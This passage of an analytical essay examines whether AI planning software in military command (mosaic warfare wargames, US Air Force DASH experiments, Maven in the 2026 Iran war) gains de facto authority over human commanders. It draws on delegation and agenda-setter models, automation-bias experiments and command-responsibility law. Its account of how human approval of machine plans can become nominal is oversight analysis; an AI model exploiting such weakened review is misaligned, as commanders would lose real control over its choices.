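Suppose two commanders have the same legal power to overrule. The first studies every plan closely (E = 0.9) and has a good staff (e = 0.9), so the staff's choice prevails with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second has little time to study the plans (E = 0.1) and uses software with e = 0.95, so the software's choice prevails with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

How much this matters depends on whether the two want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a congruence parameter, α, which in the simplest version of the model is the chance that both prefer the same project. If the superior's favorite is worth B to her and the subordinate's is otherwise worth nothing, her expected benefit, before the cost of investigating, is

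EB + (1 − E)eαB

| | E = 0.9, e = 0.9 | E = 0.1, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the subordinate's choice prevails | 0.09 | 0.855 |
| Superior's benefit if they always agree (α = 1) | 0.99B | 0.955B |
| Superior's benefit if they agree half the time (α = 0.5) | 0.945B | 0.53B |

A poorly informed commander loses very little if the software's goals always match the commander's, and nearly half the benefit if they match only half the time. Matching goals make the software's real authority harmless but don't reduce it. A defender of the staff view could reasonably answer that harmless de facto command is nothing to worry about, and that seems right where the match is good.

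A program can depart from a commander's wishes without any motive. Aghion and Tirole's subordinates deviate because they want promotion, perks or an easier job. Software has no career to advance, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) grants that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But in the interceptor example, a program that gives the town less weight than the commander does can still leave it undefended.

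*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) concludes that an agent without ambition is a "perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and its data, and that real authority therefore moves to the designers. "Perfect" is too strong, because the designers, like the analyst who set the town's value, may not understand the resulting plan any better than the commander does.

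The model also explains why a good subordinate gets less supervision. A superior keeps investigating until the gain from learning a little more equals the cost, which Aghion and Tirole write as

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

where g′(E) is the cost of a little more investigation. Suppose that this cost is simply BE and that α = 0.9, so that E = 1 − 0.9e. With a mediocre staff, at e = 0.5, the commander's E is 0.55 and the staff's choice prevails 22.5 percent of the time. With software at e = 0.95, the commander's E falls to 0.145 and the software's choice prevails 81 percent of the time. The software gains because it has a plan ready more often, and gains again because the commander checks less. The commander is not being lazy, since more checking would cost more than it was worth.

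Overload and urgency also weaken a superior's oversight. A superior with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. A mosaic force would give its commanders many units and little time. The problem is worse in air defense, because the model assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a commander with missiles on the way.

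Aghion and Tirole describe one way an uninformed superior can still use her authority. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can withhold approval until he shows that his plan would not harm her. A commander who can't follow a whole plan could do the same for dangers she can name, for example by refusing to sign until the software showed that the tanker still had an escort.

### The model with an AI in it

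Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rebuild the model around an AI and change the roles. The AI investigates on the organization's behalf and, when it succeeds, finds the option the organization would prefer, while the human has private interests. Giving the AI the final say still has a drawback, because people whom it often overrules have less reason to investigate and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

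In one version of Athey and colleagues' model, a human working under an AI that succeeds with probability E makes only enough effort to succeed with probability 1 − E. If the best option is worth B to the organization and the human's favorite is worth 0.9B, an organization without an AI gets 0.9B. If it adds an AI that succeeds 40 percent of the time and gives it the final say, it gets 0.72B. The AI has to succeed about 89 percent of the time before the organization does better than it would without one. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, or in some cases a biased one, so that its people keep making an effort.

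*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) connects this result to the difficulty of supervising systems that outpace the people who evaluate them. The effect doesn't depend on people overrating the machine, since *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that someone may rationally accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate. An officer who would be right 85 percent of the time may accept advice that is right 80 percent of the time if the extra 5 percentage points of accuracy are not worth the effort of working out the answer.

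The work that applies most closely to mosaic warfare is *Behavioural feasible set*, by Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. Park argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. All of this work concerns firms or people in general. It gives good reason to expect software to gain real authority over a busy commander, but it doesn't measure how much authority software has gained in any headquarters.

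### How software differs from a human staff

In the model, a staff and a program differ only in how much they know and how well their aims match the commander's. Real staffs also affect how much the commander knows, partly through how they explain themselves. Australian doctrine requires subordinate commanders to "backbrief", or tell the commander how they understand the mission. According to the doctrine, without this there will be two battles, the one the commander imagines and the one the subordinate is fighting. Staff officers brief their plans too, and a commander can learn a lot by noticing which questions make them hesitate.

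Software may be better than a staff at answering some questions. At any hour, it can rerun a plan with the jamming drone moved to the tanker and report the difference in seconds. It is less good at answering questions about its own assumptions. A commander who asks why the software ranked one plan above another may need someone who knows that the town's value came from an old table, and that person may be a contractor rather than a soldier. A University of Exeter account of the sociologist Anthony King's work reports that civilian technicians have moved into operational headquarters, alongside military staff, to make AI work.

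Human staffs can also object. The Australian Defence Force tells commanders to create conditions in which people can voice doubts. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) says that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome affected them personally. A program has no stake in the outcome that would lead it to look for problems.

The people who remain on the staff may not make up for this. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system for an initial plan. The plan ignored limits on resources. The players realized this after about half an hour, yet one of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the error. This is one anecdote, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge, and the system ran on GPT-4o, which later models have far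 surpassed. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but its users would also have less practice in catching them. Wilcox and Metcalf want a person to brief the plan and take responsibility for the consequences, and want users to stop and work without the machine whenever they no longer understand the plan.

A commander can replace a stubborn staff officer or tell one to change priorities. Commercial AI may be harder to redirect. Park tested language models on civilian decisions and found that the training that vendors use to instill values made one model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances called for it. The vendor sets this limit, and users cannot remove it by rewording their requests. Allocation software built for the military need not have this problem, but a headquarters that buys a general-purpose model could end up with it.

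NDU Press (2017) includes rewarding good performance and sanctioning bad in the exercise of command. People can correct a program or switch it off, but they cannot reward or sanction it. This matters less than one might think, because the threat of punishment keeps a staff officer from hiding a shortage but also tempts the officer to hide one that already exists. Software has no career to protect, so neither effect applies to it. The main loss is that a headquarters with fewer officers has fewer people whose careers depend on the plan being sound.

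Speed is the reason for using the software. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, say that AI can cut decision time from days to minutes, and they want smaller staffs whose members verify its recommendations. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, the company whose system the War College team used. The slowness of a human staff helps the commander, who sees the plan take shape, hears which ideas the staff dropped, and can redirect the work on the second day. A commander who receives a finished plan after two minutes has to work out from the plan itself how it developed and which ideas were dropped.

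The biggest difference from a human staff may be that one program can serve every headquarters. Suppose twenty headquarters each have a 5 percent chance of misjudging a certain kind of situation. If their staffs err independently, on average one of the twenty will get it wrong, and its neighbors can probably cover for it. If all twenty use the same program, there is a 5 percent chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a force can survive one bad plan more easily than twenty. On the other hand, engineers who find a fault in the program can fix it everywhere at once, which isn't possible with twenty human staffs.

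Shared software also weakens supervision from above. A general who doubts a colonel's plan can normally ask another staff to review it, but a staff using the same software with the same values will probably find the plan sensible. Even Ludendorff did not write both the plans of every division and the reports his superiors used to check them.

### Effective control in criminal law

International criminal law has a test for identifying commanders who lack the title. The main precedent is the Čelebići case, named after a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured detainees in 1992. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked who had "effective control" over the guards, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. In 1998 it convicted Zdravko Mucić as the camp's de facto commander, regardless of his formal appointment. It did not hold his deputy,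 Hazim Delić, responsible as a superior, although Delić had influence over the guards and had committed crimes himself. The appeal judges confirmed that even substantial influence is not enough without effective control.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, similarly covers military commanders and anyone "effectively acting as a military commander". They are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to report them for investigation. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the principle predates the court and applies beyond it.

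Software fails this test. It might prevent some crimes, for example by refusing to assign a unit, but it cannot discipline a soldier or open an investigation, and the court can try only human beings. A defender of the staff reply could therefore say that the law has already settled the matter, because a program has at most the kind of influence Delić had.

But the tribunal was asking who should answer for a crime, not who chose the plan. A general who can court-martial every soldier in a force has effective control over it even if a chief of staff made all the operational choices. The legal test is good evidence that a court would not treat software as a commander, but it doesn't show that a human made the choices premise 5 is about.

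A human commander who cannot follow the software's plan would usually still pass the test. He can stop a lieutenant from shooting prisoners, or punish one who has, without understanding how a program distributed the drones. His knowledge of the crimes is harder to establish. The Yugoslav tribunal required that a commander at least have information that gave notice of the crimes, and a commander who sees only an overall chance of success may have none. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter, and a court might decide that a commander should not have relied on a plan that nobody in the headquarters could explain.

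The ability to prevent also depends on time. An officer writing for The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorize a strike that an AI system has recommended. The legal adviser has thirty of those seconds, and neither of them built the system or can fully audit it. The commander can still refuse, so the control is real, but it amounts to a veto. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard such a commander has to meet. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to act as responsible commanders. This information would help before a battle, but it would not explain any particular plan during one.

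The doctrine makes superiors liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, so it does not cover some harm. If a badly chosen weight in the software sends a missile into a crowded street, there may be no subordinate who intended a crime. Leaving a friendly town without interceptors is probably not a crime. A commander could therefore keep full effective control in the legal sense while software determined who would go undefended.

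In a mosaic force, software would help determine whom the law holds responsible. Corn, a former US Army lawyer, stresses that the law of war relies on each force having a responsible commander. In the later case against Dragoljub Kunarac, the Yugoslav tribunal accepted that the superior of a temporary unit can be liable, but only for people under that superior's effective control at the time of the crime. If the software moves a boat crew from one lieutenant's cell to another's at noon, it also changes which lieutenant must prevent that crew's crimes that afternoon. Perhaps neither lieutenant has met the crew or chosen to take charge of it.

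## How much choice remains in approving a machine-made plan

Premise 4 is that approving the software's plan does not return the choices in it to the commander. Whether this is true depends partly on what happens if the commander rejects the plan. In a 1970s study of votes on public spending, two researchers worked out how the outcome of a rejection affects the choice.

### What an approver will accept

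In some American states, a school board proposes a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) call whoever writes the proposal the agenda setter. The setter has a kind of monopoly, because nobody else can put an alternative on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all. Voters accept any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback.

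Suppose a commander can only accept or refuse a plan, and a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much risk the plan takes with the force. The commander wants 50, and likes a plan less the further it is from 50. If refusal leaves the force at 20, which is 30 points too low, the commander will accept a plan as high as 80, which is 30 points too high. In general, if refusal leaves the force at a level r no higher than 50, the highest risk the commander will accept is 2 × 50 − r.

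| Risk level if the commander refuses | Plans the commander will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 50 | Only 50 |

A commander who wants 50 but approves 80 has not been careless, because 80 was no worse than refusing. The proposer's power comes from the bad fallback. Oregon's school budgets later provided a test of this. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited school districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening a low fallback.

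Unlike a school superintendent, control software has no wishes, so its scoring rule determines what it proposes, which is not necessarily 80. If the rule matches the commander's priorities, the software proposes 50 and the commander loses nothing by approving. But if a badly chosen weight puts the plan at 70, the commander will approve that too, so approval shows only that the plan was between 20 and 80.

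The interceptor example shows how wide this range can be. Suppose the commander values the town at 5, but the software assigns it a value of 2 and so proposes two interceptors for the airfield, two for the port and none for the town. By the commander's values, this plan has an expected loss of 9, compared with 21 if nothing launches, so the commander should approve it. If the alternative is to launch none, the commander should approve any of the fifteen ways to divide four interceptors, even sending all four to the town.

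A commander who can write a plan is in a much stronger position. If the commander could enter 2, 1, 1 by hand, the expected loss would be 8, so the software's plan would no longer be good enough. Of the fifteen possible plans, the commander would accept only 2, 1, 1. A staff that can still plan by hand protects the commander's choice, even if the commander rarely uses that ability. This protection is weaker if hand planning is slow or the staff is out of practice, because the fallback is then a late or poor plan.

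Romer and Rosenthal also find, in a result they call seemingly perverse, that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with having no schools. A military version would be a modest defense that starts without approval, such as one interceptor for each site. The commander would lose the veto over the first three interceptors but could then reject a bad plan for the fourth without leaving the sites undefended. Requiring human approval for every launch can therefore weaken human command by making refusal too dangerous.

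Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that this very simple model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. One simplification that favors the approver is that voters know the size of the proposed budget. A commander who sees only a plan's overall chance of success might mistake a plan at 85 for one at 60.

### The three mosaic wargames

Clark and colleagues gave players in their wargames a choice quite close to the one in the model. They ran three games set in about 2035, with a stronger opponent each time. In the first, a US force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, the force confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies, and had to rescue hostages and retrieve nuclear material. In the third, it attacked a network of radars, missiles and air defenses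 in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

Two American teams played each scenario with forces of roughly equal total strength. The traditional team had the force that current Pentagon plans would produce, and it planned by hand. The mosaic team had many small units and used the control software. The organizers scripted the enemy's moves instead of using a live opponent, and a control cell judged whether the script should change in response to what a team did. After each turn, which covered two to six hours of fighting, the control cell calculated the results with a model that involved no chance.

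Since real control software did not exist, the mosaic players used a mock-up. They could pick one of its three plans or rerun it with new orders, but could not write their own. Clark and colleagues set this rule because they expected players who wrote plans to fall back on doctrine or habit. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the concept can do, but it also removed the option that does most to limit a proposer's power, which is writing a different plan.

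One aim of the games was to find out whether commanders could come to trust the software's plans. Clark and colleagues report that players quickly accepted the software and most of what it proposed, and tended to accept the units and implied tactics "without significant question or analysis". They attribute this to the mock-up, which could not simulate a plan properly and described the units in extremely simple terms. Because players had little to analyze, their acceptance is weak evidence either that officers would defer to real software or that they could develop well-founded trust in it.

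The players had a score for each of the three plans, a "figure of merit" that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the criteria in the task orders. Clark and colleagues say that teams focused on this score when choosing a plan, even though it was not a true measure of the force's capability.

A commander who picks the plan with the highest combined score lets whoever set the weights decide how much departure from the orders is acceptable for a gain in effectiveness. Suppose one plan scores 90 for effectiveness and 60 for following the orders, and another scores 70 and 80. With equal weights, both get 75. If effectiveness counts for 60 percent, the first plan wins by 78 to 74, and if it counts for 40 percent, the second wins by 76 to 72.

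Players also thought of the plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time fine-tuning them. This helps explain why the mosaic cells planned faster and more consistently than the traditional team. Fine-tuning is efficient if the mistakes are in the unfinished part of the plan, but players may never notice a mistake in a part that looks complete, such as a tanker with no escort.

Other evidence from the games counts against premise 4. Players varied their inputs and learned how the software worked by watching the plans change. They refused some plans and asked for explanations the mock-up could not give, such as how the units would communicate and what each one contributed.

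Commanders were more likely to question a unit's place in a plan when the combination of units was unusual. Clark and colleagues expect better explanations to make commanders less inclined to break up the software's force packages and reallocate the units. But reallocating units is how a commander would take a choice back from the software, so a good explanation should sometimes encourage it, even if a designer sees it as a lack of trust.

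The mosaic players also carried out their strategy better. In the third game, both teams chose to attack rapidly and simultaneously across the western Indian Ocean, but only the mosaic team managed to. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases. It lost more units than the traditional team, but they cost less than a third as much. The traditional team lost many expensive ships and aircraft early and had to attack its targets one after another. It took so long to plan its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth.

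The mosaic players chose when to spread out and when to concentrate, so they got roughly the level of risk they wanted for each group of tasks. Premise 4 therefore looks false for that choice. The games provide much less evidence about choices within a plan. A team can carry out its strategy very well while the software determines which boat crew takes the greatest risk.

The mosaic team's success is also hard to credit to its control of the software, because the team had more people and a different force. The extra people may have let it plan more tasks at once, although a smaller team may find it easier to agree. Its force had many cheap units that it could lose without much harm. Clark and colleagues do not report the figures that would have been most useful for judging premise 4: how often players refused all three plans, how many times they reran the software, and how often they chose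 something other than the highest-scoring plan.

### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has since tested working software with serving personnel in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Seven teams of developers took part in DASH-2, the weapon-matching experiment mentioned earlier, in summer 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the group running the series, said that people using traditional methods made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools made ten in about eight seconds.

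Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather. A reviewer needs to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch an error like this. The general concluded that a human would have to check the plans and make the decision for the foreseeable future.

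A person could not check every solution at the volume the AI tools reached. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account. That is about 300 solutions per problem from each vendor. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each problem would have 0.6 seconds for each of one vendor's solutions. Some rule therefore has to select the few solutions a person sees, and that rule has much of the agenda setter's power.

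Henley also reports that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. For a problem with 300 recommendations, that would cut invalid ones from 90 to fewer than 30. Developers can improve such tools quickly, which is encouraging, but one edit can also affect far more recommendations than an officer could correct by reviewing them one at a time.

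In September 2025, DASH-3 tested the drafting of whole courses of action with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Of the best system's plans, 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

The gap would probably be smaller in normal work. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, listed several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately stressed the operators and gave them problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Everyone received about 20 pages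 of material beforehand, and people forgot some of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could use it. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance.

Even so, a tool that gets 97 percent of its plans right on such problems is a good planner, and DASH-3 is strong evidence that software can beat people working fast on unfamiliar material. A commander who refuses its plans may have to wait 19 minutes for a human plan that has about an even chance of failing. In the agenda model, the better the software's plans are overall compared with this fallback, the further a plan can depart from what the commander wants before refusing it becomes worthwhile.

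A set of viable plans can still offer little choice. The evaluators judged whether a plan would work, and ten workable plans could all leave the same tanker without an escort. The published results do not include which plans people chose, how often they took the first one on the list, or whether they knew what they were giving up.

There is some sign that people revised the plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began as a skeptic, told Henley that some were about "80% solutions" and that the AI gave the operators "a solid starting point to build from". The mosaic players could not build on a draft, and the operators' ability to do so makes premise 4 harder to defend. A draft can still shape the final plan by making one approach easiest to continue, but the operator can at least change it.

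The Air Force divides the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and drafting courses of action is only one of them. People could step in at the other 12, though the Air Force could automate those too. In May 2026 it linked three tools in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended what the force could do about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting units. If the first tool leaves out an option, the other two never work on it and the commander never sees it.

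Ohlund wants the software to offer commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. A captain in the experiment said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could do five or six in that time with the tools. That leaves roughly ten minutes for each, which is far more than eight seconds and perhaps enough for a real review, but nobody has reported how the team spent that time.

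Ohlund also told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that such tools could give commanders many more viable options. But the number of options matters less than how much they differ. For a commander who wants a risk level of 50, ten plans with risk levels between 75 and 80 offer less choice than two plans at 45 and 80.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment in which researchers gathered data on how operators coped and how each crew carried out the process. Ohlund says in the article that the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs without a perfect answer. Such tests would provide more evidence about premise 4, because several plans would count as viable and participants would have to decide what to sacrifice.

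### How readily officers defer to automated advice

A commander with a good range of plans and time to read them might still accept whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice, and "algorithm aversion" for the opposite tendency, rejecting advice because it comes from a machine. If automation bias were strong among officers, premise 4 would be true almost regardless of how designers built the software.

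Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The experimenters then usually gave the cadet advice, which they said came from an AI or a human analyst and which was sometimes wrong. The cadet could keep or change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from a survey that two of the researchers had run in nine countries in 2022.

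In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source had undergone extensive testing, and whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference.

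Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but they acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer. The cadets also took part three years after the public and knew more about AI, so the experiment cannot show whether West Point's training caused the difference between the groups.

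*Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a more realistic task, in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel responded to a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information closed the gap. He stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

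The Australian Army Research Centre describes similar results from simulations of decisions about lethal force. Its researchers concluded that people who work with an AI tool may give its advice no weight. Together these experiments make it hard to argue that officers approve whatever a machine proposes. A defender of mosaic warfare can fairly use them against any version of premise 4 that rests on blind trust.

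This evidence does less to counter the argument that a machine holds de facto command because it sets the agenda. The Israeli experiment compared how readily participants approved strikes on advice from a machine and from a human, but it did not show whether they examined either kind of advice closely enough. Participants could also refuse a strike, in which case nobody fired. A commander with three missiles approaching cannot comfortably do nothing, and may approve a plan despite distrusting the software that made it.

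The tasks were also much smaller than a commander's. Participants judged one aircraft or one strike and could see what they had to judge. In a plan for a whole force, the important fact may be something absent, such as an interceptor that nobody sent to the town. Leaving the town undefended in this way would be an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has not prompted them. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure such errors.

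The cadets also had the advantage of giving their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. In mosaic warfare, commanders set the tasks first but see the software's allocation before working out their own. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, argue that deference interferes with operators' duty to exercise their own judgment, and they propose tools that deliberately add friction. A headquarters could copy the cadets, for example by requiring the commander to say which sites must have cover before the plans appear on the screen. This would take perhaps a minute, which may be too long once missiles are in the air but is easy to spare when planning the next day's operation.

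## What systems in use show

No military is known to operate a full mosaic force, but several have used software in combat that does part of the same work. The table compares four systems. US headquarters use Maven Smart System to find and strike targets, Israel uses Fire Factory to plan air raids, and Ukraine uses GIS Arta to match guns to targets. The table describes the fourth, the US air defense missile system Patriot, as it worked in 2003.

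| System | What the software settles | What it proposes | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Which objects it brings to a user's attention | Targets and their ranking, the unit to strike each one, and the method | The war's aims and pace, the chain of command, and approval |
| Fire Factory | Nothing, by the Israeli military's account | Weapon loads, priorities, the aircraft for each target, and a schedule | Approval of targets and raids |
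| GIS Arta | Unclear | The gun for each target | The aims of the battle and where the guns deploy |
| Patriot in automatic mode | What counts as an incoming missile, and when to launch | Little, since it acts on its own | Which area to defend, and when to turn the mode on |

None of the four systems is known to decide which units serve under which officer. Assigning units to officers is the part of mosaic warfare that most closely matches the statute, so systems in use can test the argument only for smaller choices, such as who strikes what, in what order and at what risk.

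### Maven from detection to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have AI search drone video that nobody had time to watch. Palantir has been its main industry partner since shortly after Google withdrew in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform that grew out of the project. In 2024, the platform combined 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and people check the labels.

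Software that only marks objects can still start a chain of decisions that ends in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. Maven's only part was to bring the vehicle to the attention of the commander, who decided to strike.

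According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can also have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. A commander who works down such a list follows the priorities of whoever defined "strategic importance" for the program.

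The next step most resembles mosaic warfare. In public demonstrations, a user selects a target and compares the aircraft or other units that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on an enthusiasts' site, calls the tool for this the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. The tool takes into account which weapons suit the target, what each aircraft is carrying, how long it can stay in the air, and where friendly troops are. Maven also drafts courses of action that cover the direction of attack and the munitions.

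The user of such a list is better placed than the players in the mosaic wargames, because a user who dislikes the first aircraft can pick the second. But the list compares units for only one target. If the first aircraft carries the last two bombs that can penetrate a bunker, the user also needs to know that another task will require those bombs tomorrow.

In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer and one of Maven's overseers, said his office was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting them to logistics and supply for a war lasting months (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Logistics staffs presumably track stocks in other systems, but a gap like this could still cause a shortage like the one in the earlier example of the 60 long-range missiles.

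Once the user has chosen a plan, the same program can send the order. Sandboxx reports that Maven sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and that by 2023 it was generating artillery fire missions during real operations from Qatar. ACK similarly relayed a chosen plan during its trial. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision on whether to strike. Public accounts up to late November 2026 do not appear to describe any headquarters software that both chooses a plan and orders units to carry it out without a person's approval.

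*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March, citing people familiar with Palantir's ambitions, that the company expects large language models to do more of the planning. They might suggest strategies or even make targeting decisions autonomously. Language models already help Maven's users interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Anthropic supplied the first of these models but fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026, when it refused to drop contract terms that barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then turned to other suppliers. The two had been negotiating limits on what commanders could delegate, though no commander was a party to the dispute.

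Maven has become routine, growing from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a permanent budgeted program and said he wanted "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of joint command and control. The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licenses on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In November, the Pentagon renamed the office that oversees Maven the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

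### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people and was reputed to be the most efficient in US history.

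Much of the saving probably came from automating data gathering. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. The new cell could do at most 20 people's worth. Cukor was speaking loosely, and not about that cell, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the software took over some of the judging as well as the data gathering, unless the old cell did more analysis than it needed to.

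CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, since an analyst who isn't searching for printouts has more time to think, but CSIS cites no test of the claim. The comparison with 2003 measures how much work a cell can do and doesn't include how often the 20 people rejected the software's suggestions. An exercise also can't show how a small cell performs when errors kill people and headquarters wants more targets by morning.

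### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the first day's rate was one target about every 86 seconds. Over the 38 days the average was about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to consider each target, but the rate of strikes doesn't give the time spent on each decision, because many people review targets at once. The average time per target is

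(number of reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of targets

The number of reviewers is not public, so a rate of one target every 86 seconds does not show how much time they had for each one. At that rate, 42 people each working a 12-hour shift could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, while five people would have 3.6 minutes.

Reviewers can also start work before a war begins. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said that Central Command has spent decades building a list of fixed sites, such as bases, and that military lawyers scrutinize it. Reviewers look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With two shifts before the first missile, the 42 reviewers would have had an hour per target. If a mobile launcher appears at noon, nobody can have reviewed it the day before. The White House broke down part of its total into command posts, air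 defenses and industrial sites, but did not say how many targets were fixed and how many were mobile.

Better evidence that review is rushed comes from people who know the process. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies technology and conflict at the Carnegie Endowment, called the time for review "exceedingly small" in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He gave no figure either, and he was describing such systems in general.

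Feldstein's larger complaint is that leaders confused a high rate of strikes with progress toward winning. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping. The President ordered the war and his administration wanted an overwhelming opening, so the strategy did not come from the software. Maven did make a campaign of many strikes much easier to carry out, and a tool can influence what leaders want by making one option easier. That influence falls well short of de facto command, because the leaders knew they were choosing a rapid bombing campaign and could have chosen something else.

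### The school in Minab

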